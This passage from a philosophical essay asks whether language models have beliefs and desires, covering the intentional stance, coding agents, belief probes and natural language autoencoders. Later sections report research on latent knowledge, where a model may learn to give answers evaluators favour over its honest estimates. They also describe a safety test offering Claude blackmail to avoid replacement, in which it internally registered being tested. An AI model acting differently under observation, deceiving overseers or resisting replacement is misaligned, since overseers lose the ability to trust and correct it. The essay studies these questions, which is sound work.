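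Some readers will still feel that talk of a chess computer's beliefs is just a convenience. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if ascribing agency to AI systems is useful, and perhaps necessary to explain what they do, this is at least good evidence that they are agents. Dennett himself answered that nobody has a non-arbitrary way to separate real believers from things we merely find it convenient to treat as believers. Either answer applies to language models only if the intentional stance predicts their behavior well.

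### Questions about a wedding

Frankish tested ChatGPT 3.5 with the Balzac sentence. He asked whether Balzac ever married, and the model replied that he married Ewelina Hańska in Berdychiv, Ukraine, in 1850. Frankish then asked other questions about the same fact. When he asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, the model said no, Balzac and his bride were both in Berdychiv. It could name no other famous author who had married there, and it said the town mattered to Balzac because he had married a woman he deeply loved there. Finally, Frankish asked where Sally should go if Balzac is her favourite author and she wants to visit the town where her favourite author was married. The model answered Berdychiv.

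Frankish thinks that nobody could have predicted these replies without crediting the model with the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv and some grasp of what a wedding is, for instance that the people getting married have to be there. The stance doesn't let us predict the model's exact words, just as it doesn't let us predict an animal's exact path to a pool. Since the model could answer questions about a vast number of other facts, he is ready to credit it with millions of other beliefs.

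This was an informal test of an early model that developers have since replaced. In another of Frankish's trials, ChatGPT said that the wedding took place in Paris, and he admits that models make things up and contradict themselves. Such errors are weak evidence about the systems of 2026. A stronger objection is that most of the questions mention both Balzac and marriage, so a crude program that produced "Berdychiv" whenever those words appeared together would have done quite well. A better test would be to tell the model something new, such as that a recently discovered letter proves the wedding took place in another town, and see whether its answers about the bride and about Sally's trip all change to match.

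Even that result would be hard to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models' beliefs change with context far more easily than those of people or animals, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model that changed all its answers together might have learned something from the letter, or it might be playing a role. Telling these apart requires knowing what the model is trying to do.

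### The chat game

Frankish approaches this question using the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between three kinds of speech act. Suppose someone says, "Your hat is on fire." Uttering this meaningful sentence is a locutionary act. In uttering it she warns the wearer, which is an illocutionary act, and by warning him she may alarm him, which is a perlocutionary act. People almost always say things in order to do something further of this sort. Frankish grants that language models say things, but he finds no reason for them to warn or inform anyone. Humans want to communicate because they are social animals who can't meet their needs alone. A model doesn't sustain itself or reproduce, and its weights stay the same however many conversations it has.

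Frankish's solution is to treat the model like the chess computer, which we can credit with at least a desire to play chess, though it doesn't play for fun or for company. He proposes that a language model similarly wants to play the *chat game*, in which a single player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply with text that would be cooperative by the standards of human conversation. Frankish takes those standards from the philosopher Paul Grice: a contribution should be as informative as the situation calls for, true or well supported, relevant and clear. Users can change the rules for a session, for example by asking for a story, which doesn't have to be true. The model learned the rules by imitating records of human conversation rather than being programmed with them, much as a network that learned from transcripts of chess games might play fairly well but occasionally make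 an illegal move.

On this account, ChatGPT said that Balzac was married in Berdychiv because it wanted to play the game and believed this was a good move. It believed the move was good because it believed that Balzac was married there and that the fact was relevant. But it wasn't trying to inform Frankish of anything. Frankish concludes that models don't assert, advise, warn or apologise, whatever effect their words have on us. He calls them "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they believe a great deal and want almost nothing.

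The chat game gives a good explanation of playing along. A model that sets Balzac's wedding in Paris in a short story need not have changed its mind about where he married, because the request for a story changed the rules of the game. Its beliefs and its one desire can stay fixed while what it says varies.

Frankish considers whether we could say instead that the model wants to predict the next word. He thinks this would be of little use, because to predict anything it does we would have to credit it with hugely detailed beliefs about word sequences. He also considers whether people might only be playing the chat game. He concedes that if we had only their talk to go on, we might predict it just as well by describing them that way. We credit people with more because their talk is connected to everything else they do.

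This concession makes his denial that models inform or advise less secure. In a text-only conversation, a system that wants to inform the user will give the same replies as one that wants to write what a cooperative informant would write. We can't choose between the two descriptions by how well they predict the replies, so Frankish has to rely on the model's lack of needs. He follows a version of Dennett's rule that refers to a system's needs. But in *True Believers*, Dennett wrote that we should work out what an agent ought to believe "given its place in the world and its purpose", and what it ought to want on the same grounds. A clock has no needs, but its purpose is to tell people the time. If purposes count, and a company builds a chatbot to inform its customers, then the chatbot ought to want to inform them.

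*A Multi-Level view of LLM Intentionality* (2023), a pseudonymous blog post prompted by a talk that Frankish streamed on YouTube, disputes a different part of the argument. Suppose a chatbot playing correspondence chess writes "Qb4". According to Frankish, it wants only to write what a chess player might plausibly write. The post replies that we can't predict what that is without asking what someone who wanted to win would do. Similarly, to predict what a chatbot playing a therapist will say, we have to ask what someone who wanted to help this patient would say. The post concludes that the model plays the chat game and that the character it plays has further aims of its own.

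A chatbot differs from an actor playing Hamlet because it has no behaviour outside its performance that we could compare with it. A theatregoer may need to think about what Hamlet wants in order to guess the actor's next line, although there is no Hamlet, but we know that the actor isn't Hamlet because we can watch him go home after the play. On a theory that ascribes goals wherever doing so improves our predictions, the post seems to be right, and Frankish has adopted such a theory. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is also more willing than Frankish to ascribe desires to language models. It argues that everyday practice gives us grounds, though not conclusive ones, for ascribing both beliefs and desires to them, because neither requires as much of a system as consciousness does. Frankish's claim that models never assert anything is disputed too, and *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds serious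 considerations on both sides.

### "A supermind without a mind"

Frankish credits models with millions of beliefs and compares these beliefs to opinions. Both guide only what is said, and both can form without much understanding. The likeness is closer if we take the model's beliefs to be about sentences. ChatGPT would then believe, roughly, that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a sentence it can use to produce replies that count as true. Frankish suspects that this description would predict exactly the same replies as the simpler one, on which the belief is about Balzac. If so, the two descriptions would be, from a shallow point of view, "merely notational variants of each other".

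People do more with sentences than repeat them. Frankish compares them to a general who plays a war game to decide where to put real troops. This use of sentences depends on wordless abilities that people share with other animals. Dennett had pictured the kinds of minds as floors of a tower. Creatures on the ground floor have only hard-wired responses, those on the second learn by trial and error, those on the third work out the likely results of an action before trying it, and those on the fourth have language and the rest of culture to help them. Frankish adds the supermind as a penthouse. Language models, he says, have the penthouse without the lower floors, "a supermind without a mind", and if they seem to reason, they are mimicking the human reasoning in their training data.

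These claims conflict as they stand. In Frankish's theory of people, the basic mind consists of basic beliefs and desires, and he used the Balzac exchange to argue that ChatGPT has basic beliefs. A system with millions of basic beliefs and a desire that makes it act on them has a basic mind, though an odd one. Without a basic mind, it couldn't have a supermind either, because premising policies rest on basic beliefs and desires. Frankish's own theory therefore rules out "a supermind without a mind", if the phrase is taken literally.

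He can be read more charitably. He also says that models have the "machinery" of a supermind, which could mean only that they can produce sentences and derive others from them. They would then lack desires and the practical skills that explicit reasoning draws on. He half concedes this when he adds that the penthouse does have some support, a slender competence with language. On this reading, the model has a basic mind that is full of information and almost empty of motives, with a great facility for sentences on top. This claim is less striking, but it is consistent and probably what he means.

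The comparison with opinions also has problems. For Dennett, an opinion begins with an act of assent, and nothing in the Balzac exchange suggests that ChatGPT performed one. Training adjusted its weights until it tended to give a certain answer, which is closer to how basic beliefs form. Believing that a sentence is a good move also differs from being committed to its truth. A quiz contestant may give the answer she believes is on the host's card while thinking the card is wrong. Under the ordinary rules of the chat game, a good move has to be true or well supported, so the difference is hard to see until someone asks for fiction.

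Frankish's remark about notation also counts against him. If "the model has a belief about Balzac" and "the model has a belief about a sentence" are two ways of stating one fact, the model can't be more like a person with opinions on the second description than on the first. He warns that he doesn't want to press the comparison, and part of it still holds, since the model's beliefs guide only talk on either description. But this may reflect what the system can do more than what kind of belief it has. We can distinguish a person's opinion about Berdychiv from a basic belief because she does more than talk. If she has the basic belief and wants to see where Balzac was married, she buys a ticket to the right town. A program that can only produce text has no other behaviour that could show whether it has an opinion, a basic belief or both.

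### Agents that use tools

Developers have since put language models inside programs that treat some of the model's output as commands, carry them out and feed the results back to the model as new text. Such a system is now usually called an agent. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) takes coding agents as its main example. A coding agent breaks a large objective into smaller ones, writes code across several files, runs tests and tries again when something fails. It often writes out a list of steps and then follows it. Goldstein and Levinstein think it natural to say that the agent has beliefs about the current state of the code, a desire to satisfy the user's specification and an intention to carry out its plan.

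Suppose a user tells a coding agent that an online shop's software crashes on 29 February. The agent searches the files, finds a function that adds a year to a date, rewrites it and runs the tests. One test fails because the code that prints invoices relied on the old version. An observer who thinks the agent wants only to produce cooperative text can predict that it will write something suitable. To predict that it will open the invoice code next, she has to suppose that it wants the tests to pass and believes the invoice code is making one fail.

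Frankish's description doesn't fit this agent. He defined the chat game as purely verbal, with no place for moves such as bringing things, but the agent fetches and changes files. He also said that models make no further use of the results of their reasoning. The agent writes a plan and then does what the plan describes, although it takes experiments to find out whether the plan drives the action. Frankish credited people with more than a desire to chat because their talk is systematically related to the rest of their behaviour, and that reason now applies to the agent on a smaller scale.

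Frankish could point out that the agent's commands are still text and that ordinary software carries them out. But a shallow theory is about whole systems, and this system includes the software. We could still describe all its beliefs as beliefs about sentences, with one for every file, command and test result. To say which text each command will return, however, we would have to think about what is in the files, so we might as well say that the agent has beliefs about the files. Frankish rejected the next-word description because it was far too detailed to be useful, and describing the agent's beliefs as beliefs about sentences has the same problem.

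A better defence would enlarge the game. Perhaps the agent has a single basic desire, to carry out whatever task the user sets, and wants the tests to pass only as a means to that. Frankish already allows that a model can have other desires that serve its desire to chat, but only desires to produce particular pieces of text. The enlarged account keeps his idea that models have a single basic desire but gives up most of the conclusions he drew from it. Suppose the task is to make sure that a customer knows her order will be late. The agent sends a message, finds that it has bounced and tries another address. It would be unreasonable to deny that the agent is trying to inform her.

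*AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses an older example, a group of simulated characters that a language model controlled in 2023. One character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the agents considered their goals when deciding whether a new observation deserved attention. As with the coding agent's instructions, the goal is text that the system consults. It looks more like what Frankish calls a superdesire, a commitment to treat some outcome as a goal in explicit reasoning, than like an animal's thirst. Such a commitment needs a lower-level desire to keep it effective, as with the woman who avoids MSG. In the agent, a trained tendency to follow its instructions may play that part, in which case the agent has something at both levels.

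A coding agent may also have some of the skills that belong on the lower floors. An agent that tries an edit, sees a test fail and tries another is using trial and error. If it rejects an edit because it works out that the change would break the invoices, it is testing an action before taking it. Agents do much of this in words, and Frankish would say that they are mimicking people who reason in words. That might explain where the ability came from, but an agent that has never seen this shop's code before must be doing more than copying. Something also has to select each line of the plan. On Frankish's theory, fast wordless processes do this in people. In a language model, the calculation behind each token does it, and that calculation is not itself reasoning in words.

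Frankish concluded that anyone who wants to build a general intelligence should start at the bottom, with robots that have needs of their own, and add explicit reasoning last. The 2026 paper *The Emancipation of the drone* also considers building a mind in stages, through a thought experiment he conducted with Dennett. Its abstract on PhilPeople describes a remotely piloted drone whose onboard systems gradually replace its human operator. The developers of agents went in the opposite direction, starting with language and adding tools and sometimes robotic limbs. This route may be unable to supply everything that evolution did, but the order in which engineers add the parts doesn't by itself determine what the finished system can do.

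### Goals and needs

Frankish also replies to the case of the coding agent by saying that a goal acquired in training is not a need. If the tests never pass, the agent is no worse off. He makes a similar point about ethics in an interview summarised in PRISM's *Keith Frankish*. He thinks moral concern is due to creatures that "matter to themselves", which keep themselves going and have goals that matter to them because those goals protect them. He regards language models as a distraction from the search for such creatures.

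*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, quotes his phrase about conative bankruptcy with approval and goes further, taking up Dennett's 2017 suggestion that genuine minds need parts that themselves care about something in a simpler way. A typical company goes on pursuing profit when it replaces an employee, whereas a volunteer club's aims shift when members join or leave, because those aims are made up of the members' own. On this view, a language model may resemble the company, with a complicated picture of the world that serves a goal none of its parts shares.

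The reply about needs has some merit. A hungry animal looks for food without being asked, but a coding agent doesn't look for crashes unless someone gives it that task. Goldstein and Levinstein raise similar doubts. The user sets the agent's goals, each session starts without any memory of the last, and the agent's behaviour comes from a mix of training and instructions with no clear order of priority. The point about memory depends on the software, since a developer can give an agent a file of notes to keep between sessions. The mix of influences is a more lasting problem, because it may leave no single set of goals for the observer to ascribe.

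The fact that the user sets the agent's goals matters less than it seems to. A programmer may fix a crash because her manager told her to, and still want to fix it. She also wants her salary, whereas the agent has only a trained readiness to do what users ask. But explanations of what people want also end somewhere. Dennett observed that we normally stop asking why once someone cites comfort or the avoidance of pain. Evolution gave people those desires and training gave the agent its readiness to help, and it isn't obvious why an explanation can stop only at the desires that evolution produced.

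If the reply about needs is meant to show that agents have no desires, it also rules out desires that Frankish accepts. He credits the chess computer with a desire to play chess and ChatGPT with a desire to chat, although he thinks that neither has any needs. If desires require needs, he has to withdraw both, along with the beliefs, because on a shallow theory beliefs and desires come together. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defined believing something as a readiness to do what would probably get one what one wants if the belief were true. By that definition, a system without desires would have no beliefs, and models could not be cognitively rich. If desires don't require needs, predictive success decides whether a system has them, and there is at least as much reason to credit the agent with a desire to repair the shop's software as to credit ChatGPT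 with a desire to chat. *Desire homuncularism* avoids the dilemma, but only by making minds depend on how a system's parts work, which is the kind of condition that Frankish set aside in order to be generous.

The claim that still stands is that an agent can have goals even though nothing is good or bad for it. This matters for ethics, and also for control, because Frankish fears that we can't get systems to regulate themselves if they have no interests of their own. But it doesn't follow that such systems lack a basic mind. Frankish's theory requires a desire to keep one's commitments, but it is hard to see why that desire must have come from a biological need.

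Instability is a greater threat to the case for agents, and potentially the most serious, according to Goldstein and Levinstein. If a slight change of wording can make a model pursue a different goal, no list of beliefs and desires will predict its behaviour for long. They suggest that each session might count as a separate agent, an idea that Frankish also mentions in a footnote. The coding agent's belief about the invoice code would then be real but might last only an afternoon. Alternatively, they suggest that a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, underlies the varied behaviour, so that a model sometimes says what it doesn't believe. To test that, researchers would need evidence of a model's beliefs that doesn't come from what it says.

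## The view that outputs are the upper level and internal representations the lower

The main evidence about a model's beliefs, apart from what it says and does, is in its activations. This suggests a direct way to map the two-level theory onto language models, with a model's stated answers as its opinions, or something like them, and its internal representations as its basic beliefs. The mapping is attractive because answers and activations respond to different influences.

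### Answers shaped for an audience

Developers shape a model's answers in ways that have little to do with the facts. After training the model to predict text, they train it further on people's ratings of its replies. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, remark that this makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. Instructions also shape the answers, as when a company tells its chatbot not to mention a rival's products. The model may still need the facts that it leaves out or contradicts. To lie reliably about where Balzac married, for instance, it has to keep track of the real place, or it might name that place by accident.

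Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a case in which the activations contained information that the reply left out. A user gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. When the researchers traced which internal features had contributed to the reply, they found one for numbers ending in 91, which had formed while Claude was reading the question, and another for the tool's result. The first had more influence on the answer.

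Claude worked out the answer 491 without any act of assent. Its activations represented that answer more strongly than the tool's result, but the difference was only one of degree. In these respects the activations resemble basic belief. The reply resembles an opinion in that it was a flat statement to a user.

Some researchers identify beliefs with a model's internal representations. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a belief as a representation inside the model, such as one of Paris, and distinguishes it from the word "Paris" that the model may later write. To measure a belief's strength, the researchers insert the model's activations into further runs of the model and count how often the belief appears in the resulting text. If Paris and New York compete, they use the sign of the difference between the two scores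 to determine which belief governs the computation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public announcement, likewise states that people talk to Claude in words while its activations "encode Claude's thoughts".

The match also has practical appeal, because when a model writes out less of its reasoning, there is more cause to look for its beliefs outside its outputs. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

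### Latent knowledge

Other researchers assume that a model has beliefs and ask how to get it to report them. Paul Christiano and colleagues named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, explain it with an AI that answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The reports don't record sunshine, but the AI may be able to infer it, perhaps better than its developers can. The developers reward the answers they judge correct.

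An AI could get full marks in training by always giving its own best estimate, or by working out which answer the developers would judge correct and giving that one. As long as the developers make no mistakes, both policies produce the same answers. They produce different answers later, when the AI can tell that the sun was shining but the developers would think it wasn't. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback during training is right. An honest system might still be the more likely result. But if developers can't distinguish the two systems by their behaviour during training, they have a good reason to examine the AI's internal representations.

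For Friedl and colleagues, the "latent" in "latent knowledge" refers to a feature of the world that the person asking the question can't observe, although the phrase can suggest a store of facts in the activations. Neptune was latent for astronomers until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Friedl and colleagues represent an AI's beliefs as a causal model of its surroundings, and they define the AI by how its answers would change if those surroundings changed. If a wind gauge jams and always shows no wind, for example, a capable AI stops relying on it. This account of belief is closer to Dennett's dispositions than to a pattern of numbers at some layer. The problem of latent knowledge therefore doesn't depend on the direct match, although one popular approach to solving it does.

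*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, similarly justifies speaking of beliefs partly by what is inside the model but measures them only through the model's answers. It cites evidence of internal "world models" as a possible source of beliefs. To find out what a model believes, the researchers ask it several related questions and check whether the answers agree, as Frankish did with the Balzac wedding. They found that larger models pass this check more often.

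### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein set out what an internal representation would have to be like to count as a belief. They begin with the difficulty of measuring a model's beliefs from outside. Economists can get people to reveal their credences by paying them according to how accurate their reports are. A person who reports a credence of *x* in a claim receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. Someone whose real credence is 0.8 can expect 84 cents if she reports 0.8, but only 80 cents if she reports 1. This method is hard to apply to a language model, which can't receive the money and may not want it.

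Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models did too little for observers to work out their beliefs from behaviour. That is less true now that coding agents exist. But researchers can still read and alter every number in a model and restart it from exactly the same state, which was their other reason for looking inside it. They propose looking for a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with a degree of confidence, and that helps determine what the model writes. Such a mechanism counts as belief-like to the extent that it has four properties.

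*Accuracy* requires the tags to be mostly right on matters the model has had ample opportunity to learn, since true beliefs are supposed to explain why it performs well. A pattern that tracked how often people have repeated a claim would rate "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" above many obscure truths, and it would fail any test that contained enough popular errors. It might still pass an ordinary test, because researchers can only use claims whose truth they know, and most of those are also widely accepted and easy to look up.

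*Coherence* requires the tags to fit together. A representation that gives "Penguins can fly" a credence of 0.1 should give "Penguins cannot fly" about 0.9, and it should give "The cup is to the right of the dog" the same credence as "The dog is to the left of the cup". Combined claims, such as two joined by "and", should also get credences that fit those of their parts. In 2023 the computer scientists Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect truth very accurately, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after they trained the probes on some negated sentences.

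Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1. Coherence alone is too weak to identify belief, though, because a record of what most Westerners believe might be just as coherent.

*Uniformity* requires the same representation, read in the same way, to work across subjects. A pattern that marked truths about numbers but not truths about cities would fail. Marks and Tegmark found a similar failure in 2023. The direction in the activations that separated true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between affirmative and negative statements. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity, but allow that better methods might find uniformity that simple probes miss.

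*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a representation could fail only this condition. Suppose a model that plays the board game Othello stores only a list of the moves so far. A probe that had learned the rules could correctly reconstruct every square of the board from that list, even though the model had no record of the board. Only an experiment that altered the activations could distinguish this model from one that does represent the board.

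Two of these conditions, use and accuracy, correspond closely to features of basic belief. Use is a narrow version of the idea that basic belief shows in what a creature is disposed to do, and accuracy resembles Dennett's rule that an observer should start by assuming that a system's beliefs are true. Coherence fits less well. Credences ought to obey the rules of probability, but de Sousa allowed people to have conflicting dispositions that never come to mind together, and an animal can believe there is water ahead without grasping "and" or "not". Uniformity corresponds to nothing in the philosophers' accounts. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it as a practical requirement, since researchers couldn't find a model's beliefs if each one took a different form in a different place.

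A more serious mismatch is that none of the four conditions requires a wordless state. The mechanism Herrmann and Levinstein describe tags sentences, and Dennett treated sorting sentences into true and false as part of opinion. A model could meet all four conditions by keeping an internal record of the sentences it was ready to endorse. Herrmann and Levinstein partly acknowledge this in a note, where they suggest that researchers look more closely at how a model itself represents possibilities. Their conditions help to show whether a representation is belief-like, but not whether it is closer to basic belief or to opinion.

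### Boards, maps and hidden states

Goldstein and Levinstein offer better support for treating internal representations as the lower level, because many of their examples aren't tags on sentences. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation. An internal state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and result from selection. They argue that language models meet all five.

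Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of Othello moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules or description of the board. The researchers could still use probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they altered the activations to represent a different board position, the model's next moves changed to match. This worked even for positions that no legal game could produce, so the model can't simply have memorised games.

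Gurnee and Tegmark found representations of space and time in Llama 2, a general language model. Simple probes could recover where a place is and when an event happened, and the same method worked for cities and landmarks. The evidence that comes closest to a graded, unchosen belief about something unseen is from Shai and colleagues, who trained models on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The models' activations came to contain, in effect, a credence for each state the process might be in. These credences updated as the sequence went on, and their arrangement matched what probability theory predicts.

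The results aren't all favourable. Some researchers think Othello-GPT picks its moves with thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones, and others have found that models can do well on navigation tasks even when their internal map of the city is incoherent. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the case for internal representations is strong, but that it remains open whether models have stable enough dispositions to act for these representations to count as beliefs. Representation alone isn't enough for belief, since a person can own a map of a city without believing what it shows.

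### Words as source, subject and form

Basic belief is supposed to need no words, but language models learned most of what they represent from text, so one might object that the supposed lower level is also verbal. This objection combines three claims, and the evidence on each is different: that the model learned its representations from words, that the representations are about words, and that they have the form of sentences.

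Goldstein and Levinstein accept that text-only models learned everything from words, though many models now take in images as well. But the source of a belief doesn't determine whether it is an opinion or a basic belief. A woman who has read that there is a pond behind the church can walk to it when she is thirsty without saying anything to herself. Her belief came from a sentence but now works much like the animal's belief about the pool. Dennett's belief about Balzac also came from a sentence, but it has remained little more than that.

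Sceptics reply that text can't connect a system to the world. Bender and Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people using it. When the other person describes a new catapult, they argue, the octopus can't know what the description means. Goldstein and Levinstein find it unclear what the octopus could represent, and point out that it might form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. The models in Shai's experiments did something similar on a small scale, representing a process from its output alone.

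Some internal representations are clearly about words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed that when Claude is asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it already represents "rabbit" as a possible rhyme when it reaches the end of that line. A representation of rabbits in general wouldn't be enough, because "bunny" doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

Other representations don't depend on wording. Goldstein and Levinstein report a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the same core features became active for a concept whether the text was in English, French or Chinese, and only the last step of producing the reply depended on the language. Llama 2's representations of place and time also survived changes to the prompt. A model can represent Paris, or a date, in a way that doesn't depend on wording without having one general representation of truth, and this may be why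 a single "not" made a probe for truth fail. The failure could also lie in the probes, which Azaria and Mitchell fitted to affirmative sentences in much weaker models than today's.

Even a representation that works in every language could be about words rather than the things they refer to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and sometimes when she sees a horse in bad light, we can't tell from the correlation whether it represents dogs or dogs-or-dimly-lit-horses. Similarly, a pattern that accompanies every mention of Texas correlates with both the state and the set of expressions for it. Landau and Keren think that what the pattern represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

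*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". In the later steps, the pattern functioned as a representation of something with a capital. A sceptic could still redescribe this as a link between two words, just as Frankish allowed that beliefs about Balzac might be beliefs about sentences. The map of places is harder to redescribe this way because it puts towns in roughly the right relative positions, presumably including many pairs that no text mentions together.

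The growing similarity between models is weaker evidence. Huh and colleagues observed that models' representations become more similar as the models get larger, and suggested that this is because they all approximate the same reality. Landau and Keren reply that similarity doesn't determine what the representations are about. They also cite later work in which much of the similarity disappeared after researchers corrected for chance correlations, which increase as models grow.

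Activations don't look much like sentences. Llama 2 represents a city's position as a point along certain directions in a space of numbers, which is more like a mark on a map than a statement about the city. Yet some of a model's knowledge keeps traces of the sentences it came from. Models that can say who someone's mother is may be unable to say who that woman's son is, a failure known as the reversal curse. They may have stored a sentence pattern that runs in only one direction, unlike a family tree, which can be read in both. The Dallas question also required the model to combine two separate facts, somewhat as a person combines premises. There is good evidence that models have some nonverbal representations of places, dates and game boards, but much less evidence that all their knowledge takes that form.

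### Turning activations into text

If a representation isn't a sentence, researchers have to translate it to read it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares three tools for this. The logit lens treats activations from a middle layer as if they came from the last one and lists the words they would make most likely. An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained further to answer questions about activations, such as "What language is this text in?" A natural language autoencoder writes a short description of activations without needing a question. Other tools, including the Jacobian lens, yield single words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens so that it more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

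The NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one list of activations, *h*, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to produce the original numbers. Call its attempt *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for making ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the two lists, as small as possible. The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

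FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of *h* from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Copies of the model wrote nonsense at first, so the researchers started by training them on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Rewording the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that the information is in their meaning and not in a private code.

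In one safety test, Claude could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined, and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA produced the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that in such cases Claude "believed, but did not say" that someone was testing it. If outputs correspond to opinions and internal representations to basic beliefs, the NLA detected a basic belief that did not appear in the model's opinions.

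### Does the translation add precision?

Dennett held that a wordless belief is only as definite as the creature's behaviour warrants, and a description in English is usually more definite than that. In Olsen's example of telling the time from the sun, anyone who puts the guesser's wordless sense into words has to name an hour. The verbaliser similarly has to write something specific enough for the reconstructor to use.

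The NLA gets some details wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were right more often than statements about details, and that the rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. They advise reading the descriptions for themes, and giving more weight to a claim that recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

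They also deleted single claims from the descriptions to see how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, it got worse by the most when they deleted a true claim, by less when the claim was false but related, and by the least when it was false and unrelated. So the wrong chronicle may still have helped the reconstructor, because a claim with false details can be true in a vague way and point to roughly the right region of the activations.

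Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the usual training makes descriptions more useful for predicting what a model will do but also adds details that the text doesn't support. Chen's alternative treats each description as fitting a range of activations rather than a single point. In three families of models, this kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported detail. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims and extended the tool to draw on several layers and positions at once. They also found that long training can make the tool worse at some of the tasks auditors want it for.

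Better training may not be enough, because it rewards only reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that researchers treat good reconstruction as a test of faithfulness, although the training objective doesn't enforce it. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with an invented description that lists the apologetic words that trigger a state, then explains the state as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to recover the right numbers from the list of words alone, so the explanation could be false without lowering the score.

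Šekrst and Geld raise the same doubt about whether Claude believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the NLA's reports by comparing tests with real conversations, altering Claude's activations, and rewriting test questions to make them more realistic. Signs that Claude was aware of being tested rose and fell as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state which merely registered that a prompt looked artificial would rise and fall in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure moves in the right direction. If the measure flags 20 per cent of conversations, that doesn't mean Claude has a credence of 0.2 that it is in a test.

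More behaviour could narrow this down. A novelist might give Claude a contrived blackmail plot and ask what the characters should do next, which would look artificial but wouldn't be a test. If Claude's internal state and conduct were the same as in the safety test, "there is something contrived about this" would be a better description than the more specific "someone is testing me". If they differed in ways that made sense only if Claude took itself to be under test, the more specific description would be justified. On Dennett's theory, once two descriptions fit the behaviour equally well, there is no further fact about which gives the content of the belief. On a deep theory there might be such a fact, but a good reconstruction score wouldn't reveal it.

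The verbaliser therefore does something close to what Dennett thought people do when they form an opinion. It expresses a state with indefinite content as a specific sentence, much as John acquired an explicit belief about sheep when someone asked him. An NLA's description is evidence about the model's internal representations, but researchers who compare it with the model's stated answer are comparing two sentences, and some of the difference between them may come from translating the representations into words.

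## Views that reject the division: one set of beliefs, or none

Researchers who compare a model's answers with its activations usually treat the answers as what the model says and the activations as evidence of what it believes. Some philosophers reject this division and think a model has a single set of beliefs, which shows in its answers as much as in anything else it does. Others think that a model has no beliefs, or that the word "belief" doesn't yet fit, in which case there may be nothing at either level.

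### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

On a dispositional theory, believing something means being disposed to act, speak and reason as if it were true. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, whom *AI Wellbeing* quotes, added that this disposition depends on a person's needs and circumstances. For example, someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry.

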